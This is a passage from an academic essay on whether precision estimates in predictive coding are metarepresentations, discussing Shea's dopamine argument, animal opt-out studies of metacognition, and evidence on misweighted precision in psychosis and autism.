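The second content is about values inside the network, but it may still not be metarepresentation, which requires more than being about something internal. The clearest argument that a signal meets the requirement concerns dopamine. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, starts from the finding that some dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and received reward. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded these neurons in monkeys that had learned to expect a squirt of fruit juice about a second after a light or sound. The neurons fired more after the cue but did not respond to the juice that followed. They did respond to juice that came without a cue. When the cue appeared and no juice followed, their firing dropped when the juice should have arrived.

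The simplest learning rule of this kind is

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward received − old expectation)

where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose an animal expects 6 drops of juice from pressing a lever and gets 8. The reward prediction error is +2, and if α is 0.5, the expectation rises to 7.

Shea counts a signal as a metarepresentation if the content of another representation is part of the signal's correctness condition. It isn't enough for the signal to be about something that happens to be a representation. A blog post that shares the paper's title, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), explains this with a price tag. Saying that the price is lower than last week is metarepresentation because it concerns the tag's content, whereas saying that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer concerns only its form.

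According to Shea, reward prediction errors pass this test and have two kinds of content. The indicative content is that the expected reward differs from the reward received by a certain amount. The imperative content is an instruction to revise the expectation up or down in proportion. Both include the content of the expectation, 6 drops. The animal doesn't need a concept of representation for the signal to have this content, because the signal only needs conditions under which it is correct.

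Shea also considers a less demanding alternative to this reading, and discusses the philosophers Joëlle Proust's and Peter Carruthers's views on metacognitive feelings, such as the feeling of knowing a name that one can't recall. Proust accepts that these feelings help people monitor and control their thinking, but denies that they represent that thinking. On a similar account, the dopamine signal would have a content that concerns only rewards, such as "the lever has just delivered more reward than it usually does".

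The learning rule gives a reason to reject that content. Suppose the lever delivers 10 drops on average, but the animal is still learning and expects 6. It gets 8, so the signal is +2 and the expectation rises to 7, which is closer to the true average. But 8 drops is less than the lever usually delivers, so the deflationary content is false even though the signal improved the expectation. It is true, however, that the expectation was 2 drops below the reward received.

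A defender of the deflationary view could say instead that the lever has delivered more than a weighted average of its past rewards, since the learning rule makes the expectation such an average. This fails when something other than past rewards, such as the starting value or random noise, affects the stored expectation. The signal then depends on the altered expectation, and so does the size of the correction the animal needs. As with the river network, the two readings differ when there is an internal disturbance.

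Another objection, from Figdor in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, is that prediction errors are evaluations rather than representations. Evaluations are also about something, but they have a different function and different standards of correctness. Figdor builds on Brian Skyrms's theory that a signal's content is how it changes the probabilities of states of the world. For example, if two states are equally likely and a signal raises one to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1, its content is the two changes log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, and that a change in probability does not provide this. Figdor thinks his objection reflects the traditional view that all content is representation.

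An error of 4 fits her account quite well, because it gives the size of a change, and one can't recover the reading from it without knowing the prediction. If she is right, errors are not representations, so a precision estimate cannot be a metarepresentation of them, because a metarepresentation has to be about a representation. It could still be a metarepresentation of predictions or of incoming values.

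### Whether the argument extends to precision

Pain and Mann extend Shea's argument from reward signals to the prediction errors of predictive coding. They treat the lower layer as the sender of an error and the higher layer as the receiver. The error's content is that a prediction was wrong by a certain amount, which explains why adjusting the higher layer in response makes later predictions more accurate. The reward system is a very simple case of this, because it stores one number for each action and has no model of what causes what. A predictive coding hierarchy has a model with many variables, so Pain and Mann take the error to be about the particular prediction, not the whole model. Their claim is conditional, because they don't regard it as settled that brains contain such hierarchies.

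Pain and Mann also answer the objection that if errors keep a model accurate and errors are metarepresentations, a metarepresentation seems to come before the thing it represents. They reply that the model gets its content from its resemblance to the causal structure of the world, perhaps starting from a rough innate structure, and that the errors only improve its accuracy.

However, Pain and Mann also say that errors have contents about the world. In their main example, someone wakes at night and mistakes a pile of clothes on a chair for a sinister figure. They say that the predictions and the prediction errors both have the content that there is a sinister figure. It is unclear how this fits with the claim that an error's content is the inaccuracy of a prediction. Perhaps an error can have both contents, but then showing that it has one does not rule out the other.

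Even if errors are metarepresentations, it doesn't follow that precision estimates are. An error of 4 is about one prediction, which was 4 too low, while a variance of 10 is about a whole class of errors. It is also less clear that a variance concerns anyone's content. Consider three remarks about the price tags in a shop:

- "The prices on these tags vary a lot."
- "The ink on these tags is smudged."
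- "These tags are often wrong."

The first is about the tags' contents but does not imply that any tag is inaccurate. The second is only about their form, although it may be a good reason to trust them less. The third is about their accuracy, and it passes Shea's test because only something with content can be wrong. A variance could correspond to any of these. In the river network, a noisy input channel is like smudged ink, and the network can turn down its influence without representing the incoming values as true or false.

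The two signals also differ in their imperative content. For a reward prediction error, it is to change the content of an expectation. For a precision of 0.1, it is to count certain errors a tenth as much, which changes their influence but not their content. Pain and Mann allow that some signals are purely directive, with no descriptive content, and the hand-written precision schedules of Qi and colleagues seem to be examples. A learned variance responds to the errors, so it is a better candidate for describing something. But it might describe something other than the accuracy of the incoming values, and the dopamine argument doesn't rule that out.

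### Precision as internal monitoring

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has connected predictive processing with theories on which consciousness involves some kind of self-monitoring. *Conscious self-evidencing* lists metacognition among the properties of consciousness worth explaining. People sometimes monitor their experience deliberately, as when a patient rates a pain or a witness reports how confident she is. Hohwy suggests that some internal monitoring may always be present, and that it may affect or gate what we are conscious of. Within predictive processing, precision is an obvious mechanism for such a gate, because it determines how much influence a signal has.

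One argument for treating precision as monitoring is that the estimate doesn't distinguish between external causes. The variance rule gives 10 whether the cause is a boat, a gauge or a dam. These cases share only the state of the system's own signals, so the estimate seems to be about that state. But the rule doesn't distinguish internal causes from external ones either, since noise inside the network also gives 10. A smoke alarm goes off in the same way for burnt toast and burning curtains, and we don't conclude from this that it is monitoring itself.

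Monitoring would be more convincing if the system could separate its own contribution to the errors from the world's, which it could do with more evidence than one variance. With a second gauge next to the first, boats would produce errors of 2, −2, 4 and −4 at both, with a covariance of 10, while a fault in the first gauge would cause no errors at the second. If the network processed a stored reading twice, internal noise would make the two results differ. Errors from the dam would repeat every four days, so a better model could predict them. Weber and colleagues' simulated agent did a small part of this by estimating the noise in two cues separately, but it did not distinguish an unreliable sensor from a noisy scene.

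A system with separate estimates could use them differently, recalibrating the gauge when it found a fault and learning faster when the errors followed a pattern. If it used an estimate of internal noise to decide when to repeat a calculation, there would be good reason to say that estimate was about the system itself. The river network doesn't use its single variance in this way.

A reader can accept Hohwy's account of consciousness and still reject the claim that precision estimates are metarepresentations. Hohwy (2015), in *Prediction error minimization, mental and developmental disorder, and statistical theories of consciousness*, discusses the theory that conscious perception depends on Bayesian metacognition, roughly a statistical assessment of one's own perceptual signals. He separates this theory from higher-order thought theory and connects it to the global neuronal workspace theory,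 on which a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to other processes. He is looking for the mechanism that selects contents for consciousness, and precision could select them without being about them, just as attention does in Carruthers and Williams's example.

### The width of a belief

Posterior precision, the inverse of a belief's variance, is more closely tied to the state it might represent than the error precision discussed so far. After a reading of 14 on a good gauge, the hierarchical Gaussian filter's belief about the river had a mean of 13.2 and a variance of 0.8. The belief consists of the mean and the variance together, so the variance is not a separate state that monitors it.

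This makes posterior precision the best candidate for the kind of state that same-order theories describe. The belief represents the river's level, and its width seems to represent how uncertain the belief is. Since the width is part of the belief, the belief would represent something about itself. The belief also keeps its estimate of the level separate from its width, whereas multiplying an error by its precision combines the two into a single value.

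The filter also uses the width to weight the next reading. If the river's daily step and the gauge each have a variance of 1, the next prediction has a variance of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, and the reading gets a weight of 1.8/2.8, or 64 per cent. If the belief's actual errors had a variance of 3.2, the weight should be 4.2/5.2, or 81 per cent. The filter therefore does worse when the width doesn't match the belief's actual accuracy, so a theory that ties content to success seems to support the self-representing reading.

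The usual reply is that the width only spreads the belief's content over different states of the world. A belief with mean 13.2 and variance 0.8 gives a probability of 95 per cent to river levels between about 11.4 and 15.0, and all of that content is about the river. Carruthers and Williams illustrate the difference between first-order and higher-order thoughts with two lines of different length. The thought that the left-hand line is longer is first-order, and the thought "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is higher-order. A wide belief seems to be an uncertain first-order state, but it doesn't follow that it represents its own uncertainty.

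The success of the next update doesn't show whether the precision estimate is about the river or the filter's own belief. The update's correct weight depends on how far the river is likely to be from 13.2, which is also how far the belief is likely to be from the river. The filter's calculation is the same under both descriptions. The first description doesn't mention the belief, so the filter can work well without representing its belief as a belief.

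A debate about conscious perception raises a similar issue. The philosopher John Morrison argued that perceptual experiences can assign degrees of confidence, so that a distant figure may look as if it is probably a friend. The vision scientist Rachel Denison replied that precision describes the uncertainty in experience better than confidence does. On Morrison's view, the experience of the woman in the fog might assign a 70 per cent probability to a man and 30 per cent to a gatepost. On a view like Denison's, it might represent only that the shape is between 1.7 and 2.4 metres tall, and she would assign confidence when she judges what she has seen. The views differ about the form of the content, but on both the content is a man, a gatepost or a height, and neither requires the experience to represent itself.

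Researchers also dispute whether perceptual systems represent probabilities at all. If they don't, a belief's width may be only a description that scientists find useful, and the same-order theorist would have nothing in the system to cite. In a separate reply to reviewers, Shea discusses Steven Gross's attempt to resolve this dispute using Shea's theory of content.

The case that the width is about the belief is stronger if the network also has a process that reads only the widths. For example, a network might have beliefs about a river, a reservoir and the rainfall, and a controller that directs the next measurement at whichever quantity has the widest belief. The controller uses the widths to compare how certain the beliefs are, regardless of what they are about. This is a better candidate for metarepresentation, although Carruthers could say that the controller simply treats the river's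 level as the most uncertain. But the controller's state is separate from the beliefs, so the arrangement fits a higher-order theory and not a same-order one. Without the controller, the first-order reading explains everything the width does.

This problem does not arise in ordinary predictive coding networks, which have no belief width to interpret. The deep filter networks of Baskakovs and colleagues have one for each unit, but in the main benchmarks it did not respond directly to errors. It could therefore be a very poor measure of a belief's accuracy, and errors would do little to correct it.

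## What animal studies of uncertainty show about precision weighting

We cannot ask a network whether the width of its belief represents something about the world or about the belief itself. Psychologists have the same problem with animals, and since the 1990s they have used the opt-out test to study it. The animal is offered a task with a large reward for a right answer and either no reward or a delay for a wrong one. It can also decline the task, often for a smaller but certain reward. An animal that declines mainly when it would have answered wrongly must have some information about how likely it is to be right. Posterior precision is information of that kind, so the dispute about what these animals represent is also relevant to precision estimates.

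### Declining a hard test

*The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition* (Smith, Shields and Washburn, 2004) reviews results from monkeys, people and a bottlenose dolphin, one of the early subjects. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let him skip the tone and go on to an easier one. The tones he skipped were mostly around 2,085 hertz, which he could hardly tell from 2,100, and he wavered between the paddles most at about the same pitch. Macaques behave similarly when judging how densely dots fill a patch on a screen. According to Carruthers and Williams, most of them opt out more often as the patches get harder to classify, which spares them the pause that follows a mistake.

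Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal tested rats in 2007 with bursts of noise that lasted between two and eight seconds. A rat had to classify each burst as short or long, and bursts of around four seconds were the hardest. A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining to answer earned three. The rats declined the hard durations more often than the easy ones. On some trials they could not decline, and they then classified the hard durations less accurately than when they had chosen to take the test. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, calls this gap "accuracy divergence". If the rats had declined at random, there would have been no such gap.

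In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) made the difficulty of a test depend on memory, rather than on stimuli that can be hard to classify in themselves, such as noises and dot patterns. He showed two macaques a picture, removed it, and after a delay had them find it among four pictures. On most trials, before the four pictures appeared, a monkey chose between taking this test, which earned a peanut for a right answer, and accepting a guaranteed but less attractive pellet. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole*, a study of an Arctic fox, reports that Hampton's monkeys became less accurate and declined more tests as the delay grew, but remained accurate after long delays when they were free to decline. On some trials Hampton left out the first picture, and the monkeys declined far more often.

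An animal can also bet on an answer it has already given. In an experiment by Nate Kornell and his co-workers, macaques saw six pictures and then had to find the one that reappeared in a display of nine. They then chose between two icons, one that gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, and another that gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

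### A confidence signal in the rat brain

Adam Kepecs and his colleagues recorded from neurons while rats sniffed a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. The reward for a correct choice came after a delay of several seconds, during which the rat could give up and start a new trial. The rats tended to give up on choices they were likely to have got wrong. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, reports that the activity of about 20 per cent of the recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, predicted whether the choice had been correct.

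A simple model produces a signal of this kind. The boundary between the two categories is at 0, and a mixture lies 0.5 from it if it is hard and 1.5 if it is easy. The rat perceives the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. It chooses the side on which the percept falls, and its confidence is the percept's distance from the boundary. The averages are as follows.

| Mixture | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
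|---|---|---|
| Hard (0.5 from the boundary) | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Easy (1.5 from the boundary) | 1.64 | 0.44 |

As the mixture gets easier, confidence rises for correct choices and falls for wrong ones. The rat gets an easy mixture wrong only when noise pushes its percept across the boundary, and the percept usually lands just beyond it, so confidence is low. The orbitofrontal neurons showed this pattern.

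Proust argues from these recordings that the signal cannot just be the average reward the rat has learned to expect from a mixture, because the neurons responded differently when the same mixture led to a right choice than when it led to a wrong one. This seems right, but the model above has no state about the rat's own mind either. Its confidence comes from the percept and the boundary, and the percept is about the odour.

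Recordings from monkeys also suggest that confidence does not require a separate monitoring system. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment by Kiani and a colleague in which monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and could sometimes take a "sure bet" instead. The researchers recorded from a parietal area where firing builds up with the evidence for a choice. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) found that shortly before the monkey reports its choice, the neurons tied to that choice also carry information about its accuracy.

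### Explanations without self-monitoring

An animal may decline hard trials simply because it has learned which stimuli rarely lead to reward. The dolphin made many mistakes on tones near 2,085 hertz, so he could have learned to avoid them. In a learning model, each pairing of a stimulus with a response has a value that rises after a reward and falls after a time-out, and similar stimuli share some of the change. Near the boundary, both answers end up with low values, so declining becomes the best response. Smith's group tried to rule out this explanation by giving monkeys feedback only at the end of a block of trials, so that they could not connect a reward or a time-out with a particular stimulus. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, argued that simple reinforcement learning can account for that result as well.

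Response competition, a proposed associative mechanism that Ferrigno et al. (2019) discuss, depends on how the options are presented. If both answers and the opt-out are on the screen together, an animal only weakly drawn to either answer may press the opt-out because neither answer competes strongly with it.

Peter Carruthers rejects the associative models and accepts that the monkeys plan flexibly, but he argues that planning does not have to involve thoughts about one's own thoughts. In his *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, a monkey facing a difficult patch imagines pressing the "dense" key. Given what it knows of the experiment, it expects the press to fail, which makes the action feel bad. Opting out does not feel bad, so the monkey chooses it. Its weak belief about the patch and its desire for food cause the choice, but the monkey does not represent the belief as weak. In the memory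 test, the monkey could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever picture comes to mind, and decline if nothing does.

Studies of capuchin monkeys gave this account some support. Capuchins hardly used the opt-out in experiments where macaques did, and some researchers concluded that capuchins lack metacognition. Carruthers and a co-author suggested that they might just mind risk less than macaques. With two possible answers, a guess is rewarded half the time. When experimenters had capuchins choose among six items, so that guesses succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, the monkeys began to opt out adaptively.

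Carruthers also predicted that people who are poor at representing mental states would still opt out well but would judge their own certainty badly. Carruthers and Williams report a test of this by Nicholson and colleagues, who gave autistic and non-autistic adults an opt-out task like the monkeys' and a task in which they stated their confidence. The two groups opted out equally well, but the autistic adults judged their confidence less accurately. In both groups, the correlation between the tasks was close to zero. A correlation that low can also arise when a task measures differences between individuals poorly. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that there might also be two separate kinds of metacognition, although they see little reason to think so.

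### Transfer and missing stimuli

The monkeys' use of the opt-out seems to carry over to new tasks, which it should not do if they had only learned to avoid particular stimuli. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, macaques that had learned to decline hard perceptual trials were then tested on which of two pictures they had seen first. The test was easier when more pictures had come between the two. The monkeys declined the harder pairs more often, and they were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on the third of trials they could not decline. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found similar behaviour across several generalisation tests. A review, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, concludes that monkeys tend to decline tests after long intervals and when they have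 no sample to remember.

Trials with no sample are particularly hard for associative accounts to explain, because there is no picture that past mistakes could have made unpleasant. Hampton's monkeys also chose before the answers appeared, so the answers could not compete with the opt-out. Unfamiliarity could explain why the monkeys declined trials with no sample, but not why they also declined more ordinary trials after long delays.

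These results do little to weaken Carruthers's explanation. His rule for the memory test works in any task that depends on remembering, and it covers blank trials because no picture comes to mind on them. An expectation of failure is also general enough to transfer from judging patches to judging order. Hampton (2019) nevertheless concludes that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. "Private" is justified, since the monkeys must be using something internal. But a memory of a picture is also private, and it is about the picture, not the monkey's own mind.

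### Monitoring without metarepresentation

Proust takes a middle position, arguing that animals and young children monitor their own thinking without representing it as thinking. She calls this "procedural metacognition". It relies on cues from processing, such as how quickly an answer comes or how many alternatives the question brings to mind. Asher Koriat, whose memory experiments she draws on, calls these cues "vehicle information" because they do not depend on what the memory is about. Through learning, the cues come to produce feelings of certainty or doubt, which guide the decision to go on, stop or look again. In one model of this learning, the brain compares its present confidence with a running average of how earlier confidence turned out and corrects itself by the difference. The correction works much like a reward prediction error, but the feedback can come from the activity itself.

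Findings from three-year-olds fit the proposal fairly well. In a task matching animals with objects, their spoken confidence ratings were unreliable, but they looked longer at the smiley face that stood for high confidence when they had remembered correctly. In another experiment, children of that age could adaptively skip hard visual trials, and how well they did so was unrelated to their understanding of false beliefs. The ability to monitor uncertainty may therefore develop before the ability to think about beliefs.

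Carruthers objects that if all monitoring of this kind counts as metacognition, then so does motor control, and the notion becomes trivial. Proust answers that in metacognition the cues lead to conscious feelings, which a whole person or animal can use or disregard in deciding what to do. She contrasts this with the way the brain combines sight and sound according to how reliable each signal is, which she calls "altogether subpersonal". This combining is precision weighting, so Proust, who argues hardest for monitoring in animals, excludes from metacognition the mechanism that predictive coding networks use, unless something further makes its results available for decisions.

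Carruthers and his co-author have since come closer to her view. They now distinguish model-based metacognition, which needs at least a simple model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents some mental state without such a model. They still deny that opt-out tests provide evidence of model-based metacognition. But they accept that curiosity and failed memory searches involve a representation with the content "unknown", and that animals decide how much effort to make using a signal of how heavily their attention is engaged. A precision estimate might also be a model-free representation, but only if it represents a state of the network, as the effort signal represents the use of attention.

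### The same choice in a network

Suppose that a network has to judge whether a tone lies above or below a boundary. Its belief about the tone is a bell curve centred 0.5 above the boundary, so its best answer is "above". The probability that this answer is right equals the share of the curve on that side:

expected accuracy = Φ(d × √p)

Here d is the distance from the boundary to the centre of the belief, p is the posterior precision, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With d = 0.5, the expected accuracy is Φ(0.5) = 0.69 at a precision of 1 and Φ(0.5 × 0.4) = Φ(0.2) = 0.58 at a precision of 0.16. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and the opt-out 0.6, the network should answer at a precision of 1 and opt out at 0.16, with the switch at about 0.26.

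Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand*, complained that animal research had not properly separated monitoring from control. In the calculation, monitoring is the formula's estimate of expected accuracy, and control is the threshold that the value of the opt-out sets for that accuracy. If we raise the opt-out to 0.7, the network declines at both precisions, although its confidence is unchanged. Similarly, an animal that never opts out may judge its chances well but like taking risks, as Carruthers suspected of the capuchins.

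A network can show much of the animals' behaviour without estimating precision. Suppose its precision is fixed at 1 and it has no prior expectation, so its belief is centred on the value it receives. The tone lies 0.5 above the boundary, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the network opts out whenever the received value falls within 0.25 of the boundary, it opts out on 17 per cent of trials. It is right on 73 per cent of the tests it takes, compared with 69 per cent if it has to take them all. The network shows this accuracy divergence without any state that tracks how its reliability changes.

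Fixed precision fails when the noise changes from one trial to the next. The table gives the percentage of trials on which each network opts out.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision fixed at 1 | Correct precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 20 |

Strong noise scatters the received values further from the boundary. The fixed network treats those values as clear evidence, so it opts out less often when it is less reliable. We cannot tell from the dolphin's choices which of these networks he resembles. Hampton's monkeys declined more often after longer delays, which looks more like the network with the correct precision. But if forgetting also weakens the remembered picture, a fixed criterion might be enough to explain their choices.

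Even the better network may not represent its own state. Its value of 0.58 could mean that the tone has a 58 per cent chance of lying above the boundary, or that the network's answer has a 58 per cent chance of being right. The network answers "above", which is right exactly when the tone lies above the boundary, so on every trial the two contents are either both true or both false. Shea's argument about dopamine depended on cases where only one of two contents is true, one about the world and the other about the animal's expectation. The opt-out test provides no such cases.

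### Behaviour that a first-order account could not explain

A better test would give the network different options for different sources of uncertainty. Suppose its precision is 0.16 and it can give up a little reward to process the stored sound again, which helps only against internal noise, as in the river example. If the noise is internal, averaging two runs doubles the precision to 0.32. With the centre still at 0.5, expected accuracy rises to 0.61, just above the opt-out's 0.6. If the noise came in with the sound, expected accuracy stays at 0.58. The width of the belief is the same in both cases, so a network that chose the second run only when it would help must be using some other state. That state might still concern only a noisy component, like the remark about smudged ink, and not the truth of the network's answers.

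Bets on another system's answers would come closer to showing metarepresentation. Suppose a second network with a precision of 1 hears the same tone. The first network, with a precision of 0.16, should decline its own test but bet on the second network's answer, which it should expect to be right almost nine times in ten. A state about the tone alone cannot explain why it accepts one bet and refuses the other. A reinforcement learner could acquire this preference from the payoffs of similar bets. If the first network bet this way without such training, the natural explanation would be that it represents how often its own answers are right, and so has a state about the accuracy of its own representations.

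O'Neill (2025) describes metacognition as asking "what if" questions of a model of oneself, such as whether one could perceive a stimulus if it appeared again. Someone who hears no footsteps in a quiet room can conclude that nobody is there, but hearing none beside a waterfall is no evidence, because the water would drown them out. A first-order rule such as "waterfalls hide footsteps" covers this familiar case, but it would not explain why a listener whose hearing had just got worse became less sure that the quiet room was empty before making any mistake about it.

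## Precision estimates that are wrong: evidence from psychosis and autism

Someone whose hearing has got worse but who trusts her ears as much as ever is wrong about how reliable they are. If precision estimates could never be wrong in this way, they would not represent anything. If a brain, unlike the plain greenhouse thermometer, can get a precision wrong, something in it seems to have a correctness condition. Several groups of researchers think that brains do get precisions wrong, and that this explains some features of autism and of psychosis, in which people may hear voices or hold beliefs that no longer fit the evidence.

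### How a wrong weight could produce a symptom

Suppose a listener has learned that a tone accompanies a flash of light. After a flash she expects a loudness of 10 on some scale, but this time no tone plays, so the loudness is 0. Her best guess balances the two weighted errors, as in the earlier examples.

| | Variance of her expectation | Variance of the sound signal | Her guess | Precision of her belief |
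|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both variances right | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Expectation too precise | 0.25 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Hearing not precise enough | 4 | 16 | 8 | 0.31 |

Either mistake raises the guess to 8, so she hears a tone in silence. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (2018) presents these as two versions of the same account of hearing voices. The guess depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so we cannot tell from the guess which variance is wrong. Her certainty should differ between the two cases, but even in the last row she would be about 95 per cent sure that the loudness was above 5, so asking how confident she is might not help much.

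Theories of autism mostly propose the opposite imbalance, and they face the same ambiguity. Plank, Pior and colleagues (2026) recount in *Predicting emotional valence in autism* that Pellicano and Burr suggested in the early 2010s that autistic people have less precise priors and so rely more on their senses. Brock replied that less noise in the senses would have the same effect.

To show that a precision estimate is wrong, researchers have to know how reliable the signals really were, because a false percept can come from a sound inference. Most people see the hollow inside of a mask as a face that sticks out, because faces nearly always do. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* (2018) points out that this is the best inference from a normally accurate expectation, and that someone with a weaker expectation would see the mask correctly.

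### Hearing tones that nobody played

Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, tested 59 people in a situation much like the listener's. There were four groups of 14 or 15. Two groups had a psychotic illness, and only one of these heard voices. The other two had no diagnosis, and one of them heard voices every day.

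On each of 360 trials a checkerboard appeared, often with a quiet tone in white noise. The researchers had already measured how loud the tone had to be for each person to detect it. Early on, most tones were at this threshold, so people came to expect a tone with the checkerboard. Later, more and more trials had a fainter tone or none. People reported whether they had heard a tone and rated their confidence by holding down the response button.

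All four groups sometimes reported hearing tones when none had played. Voice-hearers did so more often and with more confidence, whether or not they were ill. The groups differed only when there was no tone or when the tone was so faint that a person would detect it a quarter of the time.

The researchers then fitted a hierarchical Gaussian filter to each person's answers. Its parameter ν is the weight of the expectation relative to the evidence. If the expectation gives a tone a probability of 0.8 and the sound alone suggests 0.2, the combined value is 0.5 when ν is 1 and 0.65 when ν is 3. Voice-hearers had a higher ν, again whether or not they were ill. From the published figures, hearing voices accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ν that diagnosis leaves unexplained, a fairly large effect. But ν is a relative weight, so it would be high for either of the mistaken listeners in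 the table.

The voice-hearers' weighting also may not have been a mistake. The four groups had similar detection thresholds, and if their hearing was equally reliable, they should all have given the evidence about the same weight. But a separate analysis of their answers found that the voice-hearers were less sensitive to the tone. If their hearing was noisier during the task, they were partly right to rely more on the expectation.

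Powers and colleagues also measured how well each person's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and found no significant difference between the groups. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that people can weight their expectations unusually and judge the accuracy of their answers about as well as others do. This is some evidence against the idea that the weighting is itself an assessment of one's own accuracy.

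Later work with this task has mostly supported the original result. According to *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (2022), people at high clinical risk of psychosis also report more of these tones. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) describes the evidence from such tasks as consistent across several samples. It adds that in some other studies, people prone to hallucinations seemed to expect speech in any noisy signal, rather than to rely more on what they had learned in the experiment.

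Studies that compare patients with healthy people agree less. *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved* (2024) found these kinds of inference largely intact in medicated people past the acute phase of schizophrenia, and notes that such comparisons have found both too much weight on priors and too little. In *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* (2026), people with more psychosis-like traits gave less weight to what they were currently seeing or hearing and more to explicit cues about what was likely. The influence of recent trials depended on the task, and the researchers reject the idea that a single strong or weak prior explains everything.

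The strong-prior account also has trouble in simulations. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (2025) treats a strong prior as slow learning, since a slow learner keeps its expectations when the evidence contradicts them. Simulated slow learners did not meet the researchers' criteria for a promising model. An observer that instead began the experiment with a bias towards hearing sounds but learned normally would lose the bias as the experiment went on, which does not match patients' behaviour.

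### Ignoring how much rewards vary

Although Powers and colleagues could not set the reliability of anyone's hearing, Haarsma, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) controlled the reliability of the rewards in their task, reported in *Precision weighting of cortical unsigned prediction error signals benefits learning*. They tested 20 people in a first episode of psychosis, 24 people at risk of it and 30 healthy controls. On each trial, the person predicted the size of a reward and then saw the actual reward. The rewards varied around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 5 or 15 (a precision of 0.04 or about 0.004), and a cue showed which applied.

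Controls and at-risk participants estimated the mean better and learned faster from their errors when the rewards varied less, but the patients did neither. The model that best fitted the patients' predictions had a constant learning rate and did not use precision, while the best model for the other groups scaled errors by precision. In brain scans of the controls, part of the superior frontal cortex responded more strongly to surprising rewards when precision was high. This difference was smaller in the patients.

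The evidence that patients ignore precision is weaker than these results suggest. Most of the formal model comparisons for the patients were not significant, and the difference in the scans covered nine voxels, the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain. The patients also had a lower average IQ than the controls (106 against 119). A learner that ignored precision would still predict better when rewards varied less, because the rewards would be closer to the mean. With a constant learning rate of 0.3, its predictions would settle to a typical distance of about 2 from the mean when rewards varied less and 6 when they varied more. The patients did not show even this improvement, so something else, perhaps poor concentration, was probably adding errors in both conditions.

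Medication is another possible explanation, since 12 of the 20 patients took antipsychotics. In a companion experiment, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors reduced the precision weighting of brain responses in healthy volunteers. But Haarsma and colleagues found no difference between medicated and unmedicated patients.

Even if the patients ignored precision, they may not have misrepresented it. The cue showed how much the rewards varied, and they might have known this but failed to use it.

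### Volatility in autism

A wrong estimate of volatility is a third cause of wrong weights. The river filter gave its next reading a weight of 64 per cent when the variance of the river's daily step was 1. If it wrongly used a variance of 4, it would give the reading a weight of 83 per cent and follow the gauge's noise too closely.

Lawson, Mathys and Rees (2017) tested for a mistake of this kind in *Adults with autism overestimate the volatility of the sensory environment*. People heard a high or low tone and then decided whether a picture showed a house or a face. The tone predicted the picture, but the association changed over time. Behaviour and pupil size indicated that unexpected pictures surprised autistic adults less than other adults, and the less surprised they were, the more severe their symptoms tended to be. The fitted filter suggested that they learned too much about volatility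 and too little from individual exceptions.

This makes sense if we measure surprise by the negative base-2 logarithm of an outcome's probability, as such models do. Suppose a tone is followed by a face five times in six and by a house otherwise. The house has a probability of one in six and a surprise of 2.6. Someone who expects associations to change might give the face a probability of only 60 per cent, which would lower the surprise of the house to 1.3.

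Plank and colleagues repeated the test with the same schedule and model, but asked participants to decide whether a face looked happy or fearful. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 22 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults over 336 trials. They found no credible difference in reaction times, pupil sizes or the parameter for background volatility. A second parameter, for how strongly changes in estimated volatility affect reaction times, was somewhat higher in the autistic group, but the probability that the difference was real was about 93 per cent, below their threshold of 95 per cent.

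This null result is not strong evidence that the effect is absent. The planned sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference in reaction times over many trials, whereas a fitted parameter gives only one number per person. With 22 people in each group, a conventional one-sided test would detect a medium-sized difference of 0.45 standard deviations only about 40% of the time. Plank and colleagues also suggest that their blocks may have been too short, since expected faces no longer produced faster answers by the end.

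Other studies disagree about the direction of the difference, and some find none:

- In *An examination of active inference in autistic adults using immersive virtual reality* (2021), autistic adults moved and looked as if their surroundings were unstable, even in stable conditions. This supports Lawson's account.
- *Testing predictive coding theories of autism spectrum disorder* found that autistic people's beliefs about volatility did not change between stable and volatile blocks, while other people's did. The researchers describe these effects as opposite to what Lawson's account predicts.
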